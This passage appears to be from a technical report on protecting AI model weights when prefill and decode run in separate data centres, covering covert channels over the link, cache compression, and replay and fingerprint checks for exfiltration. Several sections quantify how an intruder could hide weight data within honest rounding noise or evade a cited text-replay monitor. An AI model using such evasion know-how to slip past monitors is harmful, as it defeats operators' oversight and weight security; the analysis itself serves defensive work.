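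Encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of packets, so an intruder could use them to signal to someone watching the line. At 13 Gbps, about 1.1 million full-sized packets cross the link each second. On the pessimistic assumption that each packet could carry one bit of the signal, 135 kB would leak per second, ten times the cap on answers, and 1 TB would leak in about 12 weeks. The gateways can prevent this by sending fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, as in *IOValve*. This reduces throughput, but the case study's link is 87% idle on average and could probably absorb the loss.

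This arrangement suits a permanent second site much better than a temporary one. *Prefill-as-a-Service* lists "opportunistic remote capacity", meaning spare GPUs wherever they are available, among the reasons to send prefill elsewhere. But the operator would have to check and erase every borrowed host like any other spare, and examine the second building's storage, management network and staff access as thoroughly as the first's. That is probably too much work for capacity rented by the day.

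### Keeping prefill in one building

An operator that can't secure a second site can do all of its prefill locally. In the case study, a single cluster with the same budget would handle about 13% fewer requests. For a developer that regards its weights as its most valuable asset, this seems a modest reduction in capacity in exchange for removing a link that could transmit them in 80 seconds.

Users with long prompts would notice the difference more. The slowest tenth of requests wait at least 9.73 seconds for the first token in the cluster of 96 H20s, compared with at least 3.51 seconds in the more expensive two-site system.

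The operator could also install faster prefill chips at the main site. *Prefill-as-a-Service* argues against this because a cluster with two types of chip has a fixed ratio between them, so one type sits idle when the mix of prompts changes. This objection is strong for chips that can run only one phase, but weaker for the H200, which can also decode.

Some customers may not need the split. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports that Amazon and Cerebras will also offer both phases on the same hardware. The split suits large, stable workloads, but most customers have a mix of workloads, which running both phases together still serves best.

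### Sending less cache

Another approach is to shrink the cache until a slower link is enough. In *SMARTGEN*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this problem for developers who rent cloud servers with slow connections. Over a 25-gigabit link on Alibaba's cloud, transferring the caches for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as the prefill. They assumed that the prefill hosts already had three quarters of the cache from earlier requests, which shortens the computation but not the transfer.

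Their system works because a model makes heavy use of only some cache entries. For a given model, these entries tend to be at similar positions in different prompts, so the researchers find the positions in advance from sample texts. The prefill host sends those entries first, and decoding begins. If the model needs an entry that hasn't arrived, the decode host fetches it. The remaining entries follow whenever the network is idle. This cut the wait for the second token by a factor of up to 4.3, with similar accuracy.

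The method improves weight security only slightly, because it spreads the traffic out but the whole cache still crosses the link in the end. It also works poorly over long distances. In a model with 40 attention layers, a one-millisecond round trip per layer would add up to 40 milliseconds per token, while the case study's target of 40 tokens per second allows only 25 milliseconds.

An operator could skip the less important entries entirely. Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 used only 21% of its cache for a 1,000-token answer. If the same share were enough for the case study's model, the link would need 2.7 Gbps, and 1 TB would still cross in 49 minutes. However, the operator wouldn't know in advance which entries the decode host will need.

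Storing each value in fewer bits reduces the total amount of data. Luo and colleagues mention HACK, a system that uses two bits per value. If the case study's caches use 16, HACK would reduce the average traffic to 1.6 Gbps, and sending 1 TB at that rate would take about 80 minutes. Amazon plans a compression method for its Trainium4 chips, due in the second half of 2027. Hardwareluxx reports that in Amazon's own tests, the cache took up about 70% less memory with no loss of quality. A 70% reduction in traffic would increase the time to send 1 TB to 34 minutes.

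The operator would have to shrink the cache by a factor of about 250,000 to bring the traffic down to the rate of generated text. Compression can make a link between sites cheaper, but it still has to stay inside the zone.

### Recomputing a sample of the caches

The operator could also check that the data crossing the link is real cache. The receiving site holds the weights, so it can rerun prefill on a random sample of requests and compare the results with what arrived. This could reveal the attack described above, in which an accomplice records fake caches on their way to the main site. It wouldn't reveal weights that an intruder sends elsewhere, because those never reach the receiving site.

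Checking a small sample takes little compute. At the speeds in the case study, recomputing 1% of the transferred caches would take about 4% of one H200 host's time. Recomputing all of them would take as many hosts as the second site has, which would defeat the purpose of using that site.

The difficulty is that honest caches don't match exactly. Chips round the result of each calculation, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in progress. The check therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an intruder can hide data in them. Suppose each cached value has 16 bits and the check ignores the last one. At 13 Gbps, or 1.625 GB per second, the unchecked bits could carry 1 TB in

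$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.625 \times 10^{9} \times \frac{1}{16}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 9{,}800\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.7\ \text{hours}.$$

This figure is only the capacity, and an intruder who used all of it would be easy to catch. Encrypted data looks random, so the last bit would differ from the recomputed one about half the time. If the bits from honest hosts differ less often than that, a statistical test would soon detect the tampering. To avoid detection, the intruder has to change no more bits than rounding does on honest hosts, so the actual leak depends on how much rounding noise those hosts produce.

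### What replay checks on text have found

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) measures this kind of noise for output text, using replays with a fixed random seed as Rinberg and colleagues did. Across four open models on honest servers, 0.4 to 1.75% of tokens differed from the replay and 41 to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

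Their monitor also considers how close the model's choice was. Rounding can easily swap two candidates that are almost tied, but it rarely overturns a clear winner. The method has three steps:

1. On trusted traffic, the monitor measures how often an answer contains a mismatch, with separate counts for seven levels of how clear the choice was.
2. It starts a running score for each level at one. After each new answer, mismatches above the expected rate raise the score and answers without them lower it.
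3. It raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

With this threshold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving system remain like those used for calibration.

The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. It never raised a false alarm, and it caught every attacker who didn't know the random seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could make the changes look more like rounding. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught all of these attackers when they hid about 0.026 bits per token, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, it caught none at 0.03 bits.

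They also tested Rinberg and colleagues' rule as an immediate alarm. It went off in at least 98% of the honest streams and missed every attacker who didn't know the seed. The rule checks one token at a time, so even a low error rate adds up over many answers. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine the evidence, so this tests one way to use their rule.

For text, the leaks that the new monitor missed are too small for an attacker to steal the whole model. The example cluster generates about 3,300 tokens per second, so leaking 1 TB at 0.03 bits per token would take about 2,500 years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that small secrets could still get out this way. The key to an encrypted copy of the weights is one such secret, and a 32-byte key would leak in less than three seconds at that rate.

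### Would the same checks work on caches?

Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested KV caches, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The volume matters a lot because the link carries about 800 million cached values per second. The next table shows how much data an intruder could send, depending on how much room a check on the cache leaves. It assumes 16-bit values and average traffic.

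| Room left by the check | Rate of the leak | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no check | 1.6 GB/s | 10 min |
| One bit in 16 | 102 MB/s | 2.7 hours |
| 0.5% of capacity, as Rinberg and colleagues achieved for text | 8.1 MB/s | 34 hours |
| 0.03 bits per value | 3 MB/s | 3.8 days |
| One bit in 51,000 | 32 kB/s | 1 year |

A check as strict as the best results for text would therefore protect the weights for only a few days. To protect them for a year, it could allow only one hidden bit in about 3,200 values.

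A cache check does have the advantage of getting far more data from each request than a text check. A 32K-token prompt produces about 370 million 16-bit values, so a test could detect slight changes in the pattern of rounding errors after very few requests. Finding out how slight a change it could detect would require measuring honest caches.

*Activation fingerprints* are a possible alternative to comparing every value. They condense a model's intermediate values into a few numbers, for example by multiplying the values by random coefficients and adding up the results. A verifier can rerun the prompt, compute its own fingerprint, and check that the two match within a tolerance. Keys and values are also intermediate values, so the method extends easily to caches.

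The receiver would have to compute the fingerprint from the cache it received, since a compromised host could send a correct fingerprint with a fake cache. The fingerprint should then expose a cache that contains weights instead of keys and values. But a few numbers can't represent hundreds of millions of values precisely, so small changes spread across the whole cache could stay within the tolerance. A receiver that has already recomputed the cache may as well compare all of it. Fingerprints are more useful when the verifier is elsewhere and sending it the full cache would take too much bandwidth.

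Low-bit caches could make the comparison stricter. When the sender rounds each value to one of four levels, a tiny numerical difference usually disappears, and it changes the result only if the value was near the boundary between two levels. If honest hosts disagree on 1% of the values and an intruder can set those freely, the intruder could leak about 1 MB per second, so 1 TB would take 11 days instead of hours. The 1% is a guess and would vary with the model.

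Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest models, are likely to be harder to check. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests, the two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the others. The researchers suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, causing larger differences in later layers, although four models are too few to establish this. The same process would affect the keys and values in those layers.

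Running prefill and decode on different vendors' chips adds noise to the check. Amazon's and Cerebras's chips calculate differently, so recomputing a Trainium chip's cache on a CS-3 would produce more harmless numerical differences than recomputing it on another Trainium. The operator could keep a few machines of the prefill type for checking, with the same software as the senders, and recalibrate the check whenever that software changes.
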